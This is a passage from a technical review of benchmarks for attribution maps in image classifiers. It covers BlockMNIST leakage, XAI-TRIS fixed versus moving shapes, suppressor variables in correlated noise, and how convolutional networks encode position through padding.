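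The ten-number example shows why this training changes the gradient. Suppose an image has $+1$ in the third position and an attacker can change each number by up to 0.35. Lowering each of the first five numbers by 0.35 reduces their sum from 1 to $1 - 5 \times 0.35 = -0.75$, so the network that adds them up gives the wrong answer. Lowering each by anything more than 0.2 is enough.

A network can resist this attack if it processes each position separately and does not respond to small values. Suppose it has one neuron per position that responds only to values above $1/3$ and another that responds only to values below $-1/3$. After the attack, the third number is still 0.65, while the other four are $-0.35$ and only weakly activate their negative neurons. With responses proportional to $3x-1$ and $-3x-1$, the total is $0.95 - 4 \times 0.05 = 0.75$, so the network still gives the right answer.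 On the original image, only the neuron for the third position is active, so the gradient is zero at every other position. When Shah and colleagues trained the network with 10,000 hidden neurons against attacks of this size, its gradient did highlight the actual position.

They couldn't prove that adversarial training leads to such a network, but they conjecture that it does for attacks close to 0.5. They did prove that the conjectured network has the right gradient. As stated, the conjecture can't hold for $d = 10$, because its thresholds of $\pm 1/3$ fail once the attack exceeds 0.4. A network with thresholds of $\pm 1/2$ would withstand any attack below 0.5 and would also put the whole gradient on the actual position, so a version of the conjecture with different thresholds may be true.

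*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a more general explanation. It divides an image into a signal and a distractor, the part that is statistically independent of the class. It proves that the gradient of an ideal classifier, which uses the true probability of each image within each class, lies on the signal. A moving element therefore need not cause leakage.

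They also prove that, for very small amounts of noise, a network's gradient stays within the directions in which real images vary if and only if the network is relatively insensitive to noise in all other directions. No BlockMNIST image contains two digits, so drawing a faint digit in the null block is a change in one of those other directions. Standard training barely constrains how the network responds to such a change, but adversarial training penalizes any response that leads to the wrong class. Srinivas and colleagues give experimental evidence, but no proof, that robust networks have this selective insensitivity.

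### The same question for photographs

Besides BlockMNIST, Shah and colleagues tested gradients on four standard datasets, where nobody knows in advance which pixels are informative. They ranked the pixels of each image by gradient and made two new datasets, one that kept only the top $k$ percent of pixels and one that kept only the bottom $k$ percent. They trained a new network on each and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means that the high-ranked pixels are more informative, and a random ranking gives a difference of about zero.

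For ordinary ResNets on two photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and a ten-category version of ImageNet, the difference was negative when $k$ was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was positive on all four datasets.

Objects also vary in position across photographs, and Shah and colleagues propose leakage as a possible cause of the poor results. But leakage alone can't easily explain a negative difference. In the ten-number example, the top half of the ranking contains all five possible signal positions, so a new network can reach 100% accuracy with it, but only 50% with the bottom half, which contains nothing useful. The difference is 50 percentage points in favour of the gradient, even with the maximum possible leakage. Something else must cause the large gradients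 in photographs to fall away from the useful pixels.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Whether leakage is an error depends on what the map is supposed to measure. It may be meant to measure sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, or contribution, which is how much of the present output is due to the pixel's value compared with a baseline such as zero. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) describes input gradients as a measure of local sensitivity and groups gradient × input with Integrated Gradients as methods that assign sensitivity or attribution scores.

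In the ten-number example, the two quantities are easy to separate. The table uses the gradient of the sum $s$.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the image | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient correctly shows that a change in position 1 would change the output as much as a change in position 3. It is misleading only if read as showing where this output came from, since position 1 contributed nothing. Gradient × input assigns the whole contribution to position 3. On this reading, the standard BlockMNIST networks are sensitive to a digit in the null block because they learned that digits can appear there, and their gradients accurately reflect this sensitivity.

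Shah and colleagues accept that such maps seem natural in hindsight, but their objection concerns how people use them. Someone looking at an attribution map usually wants to know which parts of this image led to the prediction, and would take a highlighted null block to mean that the square mattered. The user cannot tell from the map that the highlighting refers to a digit that isn't there.

However, sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, because Integrated Gradients and occlusion also leaked, and both compare the actual image with an altered one. In the ten-number example, the empty positions contain zeros, so gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give them no attribution. But the null block contains bright lines, and if the network is sensitive to those pixels, multiplying by their brightness produces attribution on the square. Some of these scores may be positive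 and others negative, so that they nearly cancel. The null block would then have almost no net effect on the output, as the zeroing check suggests, but would still look bright in a map of absolute values.

Adding up the signed scores in the null block would show whether they cancel. If they do, the methods represent the individual pixels fairly but give a misleading picture of the block as a whole. If they don't, the null pattern changes the network's score even though it rarely changes the predicted class.

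### Later measurements

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, measured leakage with Integrated Gradients. They chose this method because the plain gradient can become very small when a network's output levels off. With $x_N$ for the pixels of the null block and $f$ for the network's output, their measure is the average over images of

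$$\left\| x_N \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x_N)}{\partial x_N}\, d\alpha \right\|_2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each pixel's value by its own accumulated gradient, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. A network with no attribution on the null block would score 0.

| Training | Leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.12% |
| Adversarial, attack computed in one step | 3.324 | 99.02% |
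| Adversarial, attack refined over several steps | 2.313 | 98.97% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 3.461 | 94.56% |
| Penalty on second derivatives | 4.258 | 98.48% |
| New penalty proposed by Yang and colleagues | 2.259 | 93.05% |

The stronger form of adversarial training lowered leakage by only 37%, whereas the maps from 2021 seemed to show almost no leakage. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness isn't enough to suppress leakage. Penalising the input gradient, for example, made the network considerably more resistant to attack but lowered leakage by only 5%. Their own penalty produced the lowest leakage but reduced accuracy by about six percentage points.

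The measure has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the scale of the network's output. Doubling all the scores before softmax would double the leakage without changing any decision or the distribution of attribution within the map, so some of the reduction could come from smaller scores overall. Dividing the attribution on the null block by the total for the image would remove this effect. Second, squaring prevents positive and negative attributions from cancelling. Two null pixels with attributions of $+3$ and $-3$ have no net effect but give a leakage of 4.2.

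Much the same group returned to BlockMNIST in March 2026 with *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). They treat leakage as a fault of the network and try to repair it by editing a trained network's weights. They take an image with an unwanted feature and a cleaned copy, use attribution to choose the layer most responsible, and change that layer so that the first image produces the internal activity of the second. With a single cleaned image, this lowered leakage from 3.597 to 2.417, while accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 99.03%. Ordinary retraining of the last convolutional layer with 20 cleaned images lowered it to 2.929.

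Yang and colleagues define leakage as a classifier's reliance on uninformative artefacts. This claim is stronger than that of Shah and colleagues, who found in 2021 that removing the null pattern almost never changed the prediction. The repair doesn't establish that the original network relied on the square, because the edited network could rely less on the square, respond less to a digit in its place, or produce smaller scores overall. To separate the first two possibilities, one could record the raw score before and after the edit, first with the null block blanked and then with a faint digit drawn in it. If the edit reduced only the response to the faint digit, the original network had been sensitive to a possible digit and had not relied on the square.

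## Fixed and moved shapes in noise: XAI-TRIS

In BlockMNIST, the digit can appear in only two places. In XAI-TRIS, which Clark and colleagues published in 2023, a shape either has the same position in every image or can appear anywhere. The shapes are set in noise, and some are too faint to see. The images with moving shapes differ from the others in several ways besides placement, so comparing the two kinds of image doesn't isolate the effect of placement.

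### Four ways to hide a tetromino

XAI-TRIS uses T- and L-shaped tetrominoes, which are shapes made of four square blocks as in the game Tetris, on images of 64×64 pixels. The background is white noise, in which every pixel has its own random value; correlated noise, which is white noise blurred so that nearby pixels have similar values; or a greyscale photograph from ImageNet. Clark and colleagues combined each kind of background with four scenarios and made 40,000 images for each combination.

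| Scenario | First class | Second class | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | T near the top left | L near the bottom right | Fixed |
| MULT | T near the top left | L near the bottom right | Fixed |
| XOR | T and L both brighter or both darker than the background | One brighter and one darker | Fixed |
| RIGID | T | L | Random, and turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees |

In LIN, XOR and RIGID, an image is a weighted sum of shape and background:

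$$x = \alpha\, R(H(a)) + (1-\alpha)\, G(\eta)$$

Here $a$ is the shape, $H$ softens its edges, and $R$ moves and turns it in RIGID but does nothing in the other scenarios. The background is $\eta$, and $G$ blurs it if the noise should be correlated. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the shape. In MULT, the shape instead shrinks the background values beneath it towards zero:

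$$x = \big(1 - \alpha\, R(H(a))\big)\, G(\eta)$$

Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. For each scenario and background, they looked for a value of $\alpha$ that gave an average test accuracy of at least 80%. The linear model did no better than guessing in scenarios other than LIN, so they used it only in LIN.

### When an empty place is evidence

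In LIN and MULT, the mask covers both places in every image, because the empty one is as informative as the filled one. In RIGID, the shape moves from image to image, and either shape could have appeared in an empty place. An empty place therefore provides almost no information, so the mask covers only the shape in the image.

A network needs only one of the two places to solve LIN. If it uses only the top left, and a map spreads its attribution evenly over that place, the map has a relevance mass accuracy of 1 but a rank accuracy of about one half. If the two places are 40 pixels apart, half of the attribution has to be moved 40 pixels to match the mask, so the score based on the earth mover's distance is about 0.78. Clark and colleagues added mass accuracy to their measures because it doesn't penalise a map for leaving out part of the mask.

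XOR shows a difficulty with defining importance by statistical association with the class. The T and the L are each brighter than the background in half of the images of each class, so no single pixel of either shape reveals the class, and the two shapes must be considered together. A test that examined one pixel at a time would therefore leave the XOR mask empty. The mask depends on the other part of the definition, which is that the builder linked the pixels to the class by construction.

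*Feature salience* tests whether attribution methods recognise when the absence of a feature is informative. It puts a translucent watermark at a fixed place on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs. A photograph with the mark is therefore four times as likely to show a dog as a cat, and one without it is four times as likely to show a cat. The networks used this cue, since their probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat was 0.92 on these photographs but only 0.79 when the mark was equally common in both classes.

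The five attribution methods tested nevertheless highlighted the area much more when it contained the mark. Without the mark, the area received about as much attribution per pixel as the rest of the image. The same was true for networks that had never seen a watermark in training, and *Feature salience* reports equivalent results for watermarks in varying positions.

However, the missing highlight isn't necessarily an error. A network could have a neuron that detects the mark and raises the score for "dog", and a constant that favours "cat" in every image. When the mark is absent, the neuron outputs zero and the constant makes the answer "cat", so no pixel in the empty area contributes to the result. A map can represent this network correctly and still fail a test that requires the empty area to be highlighted.

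### One average map for all images

For the three fixed scenarios, Clark and colleagues also averaged the absolute attribution maps of all correctly classified images. They didn't do this for RIGID, because it has no fixed pattern to compare with the average.

Suppose a method gives each pixel of the shape a score of 2 and every other pixel a score of 1, with random errors on top. If the shape never moves, averaging the maps over many images removes most of the error and leaves scores of about 2 on the shape and 1 elsewhere. In RIGID, the shape covers a given pixel in about 1.6% of images, so the average is about 1.016 almost everywhere. Since the builder knows where every shape is, one could still shift and turn each map to align the shapes before averaging. The result would show which parts of a shape a method tends to highlight, but not whether it can find the shape in a particular image.

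An average of maps over images with fixed shapes can also look much better than the individual maps. In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) squares the input gradient of every training image, averages the squares pixel by pixel and uses the result as the map for every test image. The experiments use a small convolutional network and the smaller 8×8-pixel version of XAI-TRIS, where each block is a single pixel. The table gives mass accuracies on white noise.

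| Map | LIN, fixed | MULT, fixed | RIGID, moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared gradient, same for every image | 0.308 | 0.331 | 0.074 |
| Gradient of the image itself | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.348 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.365 | 0.062 | 0.784 |
| Random scores | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

The map made without the test image did better on MULT than every method that used the image, but on RIGID it was hardly better than random scores. Fainter shapes in RIGID can't explain the difference, because they are much brighter than those in LIN.

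The random scores show that Katakam's masks cover only the four pixels of the shape that is present, or 6.25% of the image. With these masks, a map that doesn't depend on the input can't score above 0.5 in the fixed scenarios. Its highest pixel lay on the shape in 49% of the LIN images and 51% of the MULT images, as expected if that pixel is in one of the two places and each shape occurs half the time. With the wider masks of Clark and colleagues, the same map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.62 on LIN and 0.66 on MULT if the two shapes are equally common.

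For RIGID, the limit is far lower. In each rotation, the shape fits in 42 places in an 8×8 image, and four of those places cover a given central pixel. If all places are equally likely, an input-independent map can score at most 4/42, or about 0.095.

Integrated Gradients scored no better than chance on MULT. Katakam blames noisy gradients, but the narrow mask may also be responsible. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the pixel's value, and the shape in MULT pushes values towards zero. The method may therefore have given more attribution to the empty place, which would count as an error under the narrow mask but as correct under the wider one.

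Katakam also multiplied each image's gradient by the square root of the average. This raised the mass accuracy from 0.300 to 0.456 on LIN but only from 0.348 to 0.357 on RIGID. The average shows where shapes usually lie, so it helps little on RIGID, where their positions vary.

Two of the other results from this study are hard to use. The networks for correlated noise were right only about half the time, so there was no working classifier to explain. The networks of Clark and colleagues reached at least 86% accuracy on images of this size with correlated noise. The overlap scores for XOR include negative values, which are impossible if the maps are non-negative and the masks contain only 0 and 1. The masks probably kept the minus signs of the darker shapes, so the scores can't support the conclusion that every method fails on XOR.

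### Suppressors in blurred noise

Correlated noise creates suppressor variables. A pixel beside the shape says nothing about the class, but its value is similar to that of the noise under the shape, so a network can subtract it. In the two-pixel example at the start, the second pixel contained exactly the noise of the first. Blurring gives only a partial match, and Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, analyse a model of this case:

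$$x_1 = s + n_1, \qquad x_2 = n_2$$

The signal $s$ is $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other. Suppose the two noise values have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, which is about the correlation between two background pixels ten columns apart in the blurred 64×64 images. The best linear classifier checks the sign of

$$x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$$

A classifier that used only the first pixel would be right 84% of the time. Subtracting 0.8 times the second pixel reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6 and raises the accuracy to 95%. The second pixel therefore receives 0.8/1.8, or 44%, of the input gradient's magnitude, even though it is not associated with the class.

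The accuracies in XAI-TRIS suggest that the networks do something similar. The networks reached 99.9% to 100% accuracy on LIN with correlated noise at $\alpha = 0.02$. With white noise at the same $\alpha$, even the best possible classifier would be right only about 82% of the time. The correlations must account for the difference, because they let a network use some pixels to cancel the noise in others.

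The attribution methods that Clark and colleagues tested usually scored lower on correlated noise than on white noise. The drop in mass accuracy was clearest on RIGID. They take this as evidence that the methods falsely attribute importance to suppressors. However, they also used a weaker signal in the RIGID images with correlated noise, with an $\alpha$ of 0.375 instead of 0.575, so part of the drop could come from fainter shapes.

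Whitening transforms the pixels of an image so that they are no longer correlated. The 2026 study tried five such transformations on the 8×8 images and trained new networks on the results. Three brought the average scores almost back to the level seen with white noise, although the benefit varied between attribution methods. In the two-pixel model, the only technique that removed the suppressor was replacing each pixel with the part of it that the other pixel can't predict, but this technique was among the least effective on images. With 64 pixels, each replacement value mixes in many other pixels, so information about the shape can end up in background pixels.

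### What happened when the shapes moved

Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods, and none was best in every test. Most did better on MULT than on RIGID, although both require a non-linear network. But the results for RIGID depended strongly on the network. Its maps for the convolutional network were among the best in the benchmark, while maps for the fully connected network were relatively better when the shapes were fixed.

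Unlike a fully connected network, a convolutional one can use a single T detector for the whole image. A difference in accuracy doesn't fully explain why the convolutional network's maps were better. In the 8×8 version with correlated noise, most methods produced better maps for the convolutional network, even though it classified only 88.8% of the RIGID images correctly, compared with 99.9% for the fully connected network.

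PatternNet and PatternAttribution did worse when the shape moved. Both try to remove suppressors by examining how each input varies together with a neuron's output over the training data. For a linear model with output $\hat{s}$, the pattern for pixel $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_i, \hat{s})}{\text{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

In the example with a correlation of 0.8, $\hat{s} = x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$. The covariance of the second pixel, the suppressor, with this output is $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$, so the pattern is 0 for the suppressor and 1 for the first pixel.

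The covariance is high at the shape's position if the shape is fixed, but spreads over all its possible positions if it moves. In Shah and colleagues' example of ten numbers, each of the five possible positions has the same covariance with their sum, so the pattern marks all five regardless of which one holds the signal.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution also tended to show both the T and the L in every image. This is correct for XOR, where both shapes are always present, and they did best there. It is also correct for LIN, but only because the mask includes the place where the missing shape would be. The comparison is less certain because software limits meant these two methods needed separately trained networks, and the convolutional ones had trouble learning XOR, so Clark and colleagues left those results out.

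LIME failed to produce sensible maps on the 64×64 images but did better on the 8×8 images, which have 64 pixels instead of 4,096.

### Beaten by an edge filter

On RIGID with correlated noise, a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and ignores the network, beat nearly all the attribution methods for both networks. This edge filter is a useful baseline because it shows how well a method could score just by finding conspicuous structure. If an attribution method scores lower, its access to the network has not helped it find the shape.

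The filter's success depends more on how visible the shapes are than on whether they move. It also beat nearly all methods on XOR with correlated noise, where the shapes are fixed. Blurred noise changes so gradually that even a faint shape can have the sharpest edges in the image. By a rough calculation from the published settings, the filter's peak response at a shape's edge is more than 30 times its typical background response in RIGID and about 2 times in XOR. In LIN, the edge response is smaller than the typical background response, so the filter would have trouble finding the shape.

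This doesn't explain the attribution methods' low scores, because the networks classified almost all of these RIGID images correctly and so had clearly detected the shapes. The scores may still reflect the definition of importance, if the maps highlighted suppressors that the networks really used. One could check this by replacing the noise around the shape with independent noise and measuring how much the accuracy falls.

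### Differences besides position

The scores for fixed and moving shapes come from very different images. The table compares the scenarios on white noise.

| | LIN | MULT | RIGID |
|---|---|---|---|
| What separates the classes | Place of the shape | Place of the shape | T or L |
| Rotation | None | None | Four orientations |
| Size of a block | 8×8 pixels | 8×8 pixels | 4×4 pixels |
| Strength $\alpha$ | 0.03 | 0.64, in a different formula | 0.575 |
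| Mask before softening the edges | 512 pixels | 512 pixels | 64 pixels |
| Mass accuracy of a uniform map | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

The values of $\alpha$ understate the difference in brightness between LIN and RIGID. Before mixing shape and noise, Clark and colleagues scale them so that their squared values add up to the same total over the dataset. The noise covers all 4,096 pixels, while the shape covers 256 in a LIN image and 64 in a RIGID image. At equal weights, a shape pixel would therefore have $\sqrt{4096/256} = 4$ times the standard deviation of the noise in LIN and $\sqrt{4096/64} = 8$ times in RIGID. Multiplying by $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ gives the brightness in the finished image:

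$$\text{LIN: } 4 \times \frac{0.03}{0.97} = 0.12 \qquad \text{RIGID: } 8 \times \frac{0.575}{0.425} = 10.8$$

A LIN shape is invisible in a single image, and a network can detect it only by combining many pixels. A RIGID shape is brighter than any noise expected in the image. If its edges weren't softened, the image itself, used as an attribution map, would have a rank accuracy of about 1. Clark and colleagues advise taking the RIGID results "with a pinch of salt" because objects in realistic images rarely stand out so much. They needed strong shapes to reach 80% accuracy, and suggest that one could instead use the same $\alpha$ in every scenario.

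RIGID's smaller masks make high scores harder to reach. A mass accuracy of 0.20 is 1.6 times the score of a uniform map in MULT but almost 13 times in RIGID. Softening the edges widens every shape by about two pixels on each side, which more than doubles the RIGID mask and enlarges the others by about two thirds, but the RIGID mask is still much smaller. Most methods' lower scores on RIGID therefore don't prove that moving shapes are harder to locate, since these scores may be better relative to chance.

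The task also changes, because a network can classify the LIN and MULT images by checking which place contains something, without telling a T from an L, whereas in RIGID it has to recognise the shapes.

A cleaner comparison would use upright shapes of the same size and strength, and would put the T and the L at one fixed place in one dataset and at random places in the other. But this would change the ground truth again. If both shapes have a row of three blocks at the top and differ only in where the fourth block is attached below it, the row is the same in every image of the fixed dataset and carries no information, so only the two possible places of the fourth block belong in the mask. When the shapes move, the network also has to use the row, because the row's position determines where the fourth block can be.

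### Removing suppressors from local explanations

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes PatternLocal, which applies the idea behind PatternNet to individual images. It first fits a simple linear model around the image, usually with LIME. It then computes how each pixel varies with the linear model's output across the training images, giving more weight to those most similar to the image. A pixel that helps the linear model only by cancelling noise should receive little attribution.

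The tests used LIN, XOR and RIGID at different signal strengths, with networks that were more than 90% accurate. For the fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on XOR and RIGID, but on RIGID with correlated noise it was about as good as the edge filters or worse. A further test on XOR kept the signal strength fixed and gradually changed the noise from white to correlated. PatternLocal's scores remained stable while those of the other methods fell. This test is better evidence that suppressors have an effect than the original comparison, in which the signal strength also changed.

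PatternLocal had an advantage in these tests because it had four parameters to tune, while LIME had one and the plain gradient and the edge filters had none. For each dataset, an automatic search tried 200 configurations and kept the one whose maps came closest to the known masks of the validation images. Users can't tune this way on real photographs, which have no such masks.

The size of the neighbourhood is particularly important. The 2025 paper proves for a small example that PatternLocal gives a suppressor exactly zero, but the proof assumes that pixels vary together within the neighbourhood as they do in the whole dataset, which is true only if the neighbourhood is wide. The two-pixel example with a correlation of 0.8 shows what happens when the neighbourhood is narrower, if the signal is normally distributed with a variance of 1 and similarity falls off as a bell curve.

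| Neighbourhood | Attribution on the suppressor, relative to the signal pixel |
|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 0 |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 | −0.40 |
| Very narrow | −0.80, as in the original linear model |

A wide neighbourhood does no harm when the shape is fixed, because every image of a class contains it in the same place. In RIGID, a wide neighbourhood includes images whose shapes are in other places. If a shape can shift by single pixels, a T has 12,084 combinations of position and rotation. About 18,000 training images contain a T, so on average only 1.5 of them show it exactly as in the image being explained, compared with all 18,000 in LIN. According to the 2025 paper, PatternLocal assumes some alignment between images and may not suit natural photographs, where objects have no standard position.

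The paper also tested the methods on the brain scans with artificial lesions from Oliveira and colleagues. The earth mover's distance between the complete map and the mask (lower is better), as a share of the largest possible distance, was 0.166 for PatternLocal, 0.131 for the Laplace filter and 0.101 for Integrated Gradients. PatternLocal had the lowest distance, 0.102, only when the comparison was limited to regions with an importance above 0.9. Even then, the share of its attribution outside the lesions was 0.83, compared with 0.54 for Integrated Gradients, although that figure varied widely between scans. These results don't support the paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

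## What else differs between the designs

In XAI-TRIS, the moving shapes differ from the fixed ones in size, brightness and task as well as placement. Benchmarks by different research groups have even less in common. The table compares the ten random and six predefined designs, five of them mosaics, in the February 2026 review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues.

| | Random (10) | Predefined (6) |
|---|---|---|
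| Simple figures | 5 | 1 |
| Complex figures | 5 | 0 |
| Real-world images | 0 | 5 |
| Uniform background | 6 | 0 |
| Elements on photographs or textures | 4 | 0 |
| No background | 0 | 6 |
| Ground truth with more than two levels of importance | 4 | 0 |
| Works with the user's own images | 0 | 5 |

### How closely the features go together

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measured these links with Cramér's V, which is 0 if two features are unrelated and 1 if they are perfectly associated. It compares each observed count $O$ with the count $E$ that one would expect if the features were unrelated:

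$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N(m-1)}} \quad \text{with} \quad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

Here $N$ is the number of benchmarks, and $m$ is the number of categories of whichever feature has fewer. Ten of the sixteen benchmarks place elements randomly, and five use real-world images. If these features were independent, we would expect $10 \times 5/16 = 3.1$ benchmarks to have both, but none do. For position and type of element, the six cells of the table give $\chi^2 = 12.4$, so $V = \sqrt{12.4/16} = 0.88$. For position and background, $V$ is 1.0.

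Of the sixteen benchmarks, all those with random placement have a background, and none of those with predefined placement do. A difference in scores between the two groups could therefore come from the background just as easily as from placement, and no statistical correction can separate the two. The toy colour dataset, which has 5×5 images, is the only overlap between the groups in the type of element.

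Grad-CAM gets opposite results on Focus mosaics and CLEVR-XAI. Placement seems to explain this, but the two tests also differ in element size and in the networks used.

The value of 1.0 is less surprising given that the choice of a mosaic determines both labels. Whole images fill all the cells of a mosaic, so the positions are predefined and no background is left. The sample is also small. Two unrelated features with these category sizes, paired at random, would typically give a V of about 0.37, close to the 0.4 at which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues start to draw a link in their graph. Predefined placement doesn't rule out a background, however. XAI-TRIS, which isn't among the sixteen, has shapes at fixed places on a background of noise.

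### No agreed winner

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also compared the benchmarks whose original papers named a best attribution method, and found no consensus on which method was best. They conclude that a method's performance depends on the network and the dataset. This is awkward because researchers built the benchmarks partly to settle disagreements between attribution methods.

Placement can't be the only cause, since benchmarks with random placement also rank methods differently from one another. Layer-wise relevance propagation ranked first on CLEVR-XAI, for instance, but Guided Backpropagation ranked first on the textured backgrounds. These two benchmarks use different scores as well as different images.

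Some methods never come first in any benchmark. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues see this as a kind of reverse consensus and a possible sign that those methods are unreliable. The evidence is weak because 13 of the 32 methods appear in only one benchmark, and even the most widely tested, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, appear in only 11. Never coming first would also count against a method that always came second.

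Rankings of attribution methods also vary in tests on ordinary photographs. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) ranks eight methods by removing pixels and recording the effect on the network, and reports that the ranking changes with the network, the dataset and the procedure. For example, a method that finds the most important pixels but orders the rest badly would do well when the test removes the most relevant pixels first and poorly when it removes the least relevant first.

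### One label for several kinds of placement

The numbers above depend on how one sorts the benchmarks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues classify BlockMNIST as predefined despite its two slots. They list the toy colour dataset under predefined positions in one passage, but under random positions when discussing how benchmarks define their ground truth. In their overview, they count six benchmarks without a background, but in a chart they count five.

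With only sixteen benchmarks, changing a single label can noticeably change V. Counting the toy colour dataset as random lowers V from 1.0 to 0.87 for position and background, and raises it from 0.88 to 1.0 for position and type of element. The types are debatable too. BlockMNIST is classed as real-world images, although it consists of handwritten digits and a drawn square. Benchmarking Attribution Methods (BAM), a dataset by Yang and Kim, is classed as complex figures, although it consists of photographed objects pasted into photographed scenes. Moving BlockMNIST to simple figures and BAM to real-world images would lower V for position and type from 0.88 to 0.64.

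"Random" and "predefined" mix up three properties that a builder can set separately:

- which positions are possible
- how often the element appears at each of them
- whether its position predicts the label.

| Dataset | Possible positions | How often | Does position predict the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy colour images | One for each group of pixels | Always | No |
| BlockMNIST-Top | The upper slot | Always | No |
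| BlockMNIST | Two slots | Half the time each | No |
| XAI-TRIS, LIN | Two places | Half the time each, if the classes are equally common | Yes, completely |
| Focus mosaics | Four cells, two of them targets | Each is a target half the time | No |
| XAI-TRIS, RIGID | Anywhere the shape fits | About equally | No |

BlockMNIST and LIN differ only in the last column, but because of that difference, only LIN has a location cue.

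The last property can also be a matter of degree. To measure it, one can compute how often a person who knew only the element's position would guess the class correctly. With $P(p,c)$ for the share of images that belong to class $c$ and have the element at position $p$, the best possible accuracy is

$$\sum_p \max_c P(p,c)$$

The best accuracy a classifier could reach from location alone is 1 for LIN and 0.5 for BlockMNIST. If BlockMNIST put the digit at the top in 70% of the images with a 0 and 30% of the images with a 1, this accuracy would be 0.7. The builder should compute it separately for the training and test images, because a network can learn a location cue that no longer works at test time.

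### How a convolutional network detects position

A location cue matters only if the network can detect position. A fully connected network can, because it has separate weights for every pixel. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and often ends by taking the average or maximum of each filter's responses over the whole image. In theory, a network that does both should respond the same way to a shape wherever it lies.

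The exception is the edge of the image, where a filter extends past the last pixel. Most networks fill the missing places with zeros, which is called zero padding, so that the output is the same size as the input. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed that this lets a network distinguish one side of an image from the other. Suppose an image is a row of five pixels, and a filter copies each value one place to the left.

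| Image | Output of the filter | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 |

The bright pixel at the left end moves out of the image, while the one at the right end stays. The largest value now shows which end the pixel was at, even though the filter applies the same weights at every position. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with a single 5×5 filter to classify whether the same patch was at the top left or the bottom right, and it made no errors.

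They also counted how many of a filter's weights reach each pixel. For a row of five pixels and a filter three pixels wide, the counts are:

| Treatment of the edges | Weights that reach each pixel |
|---|---|
| No padding | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| Zero padding, output as large as the input | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Wider zero padding, so that every weight reaches every pixel | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

Removing the padding increases the difference between the edge and the centre. Wider padding eliminates the difference, as does circular padding, which extends each edge with content from the opposite side of the image.

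Deep networks carry this effect inwards, because each layer passes on information from further away. To measure how far it reaches, Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs at the top left or bottom right of a black square and surrounded the square with a black border of increasing width. A ResNet-18 could still tell the two places apart with a border of 128 pixels, whereas no pixel in a standard 224×224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from the edge. BagNet, whose outputs each depend on a patch of only 33×33 pixels, could not tell them apart far from the edge.

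### Reading position out of trained networks

The ResNet-18 experiment used a task that required position. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in networks trained to classify photographs. They froze each network and trained one small convolutional layer on its features to produce the same target for every image, such as a picture that brightens steadily from left to right. The photograph's content doesn't determine this target, so the layer can succeed only if the features contain position information.

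The table gives the rank correlation between the output and the left-to-right target on new photographs. The small layer had no padding of its own except where the table lists padding.

| Source of the features | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The photograph itself | 0.012 |
| The photograph itself, with padding of one pixel in the small layer | 0.274 |
| The photograph itself, with padding of two pixels | 0.397 |
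| VGG16 | 0.742 |
| VGG16 with its padding removed | 0.381 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.933 |

On plain black images, the correlation was 0.751 for VGG16 and 0.987 for ResNet-152, so the networks can detect position without objects in the image. The deeper layers of VGG16 contained more position information than the early ones.

Islam and colleagues conclude that zero padding is a main source of the information. Their comparison with the padding removed does not fully isolate its effect, because the network kept weights it had learned with padding, and removing it may have damaged the features in other ways. The remaining correlation of 0.381 fits Kayhan and van Gemert's count, in which a network without padding still treats the edges differently. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), studies these border effects further.

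Averaging over the whole image doesn't remove information about position either. According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), networks encode position in the channels, which are the separate grids of responses that the filters produce. For example, suppose one channel responds only to shapes on the left and another only to shapes on the right. After averaging, a shape on the left gives a pair of values such as (0.2, 0) and one on the right gives (0, 0.2), so the classifier can still distinguish them.

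### From detecting position to using it

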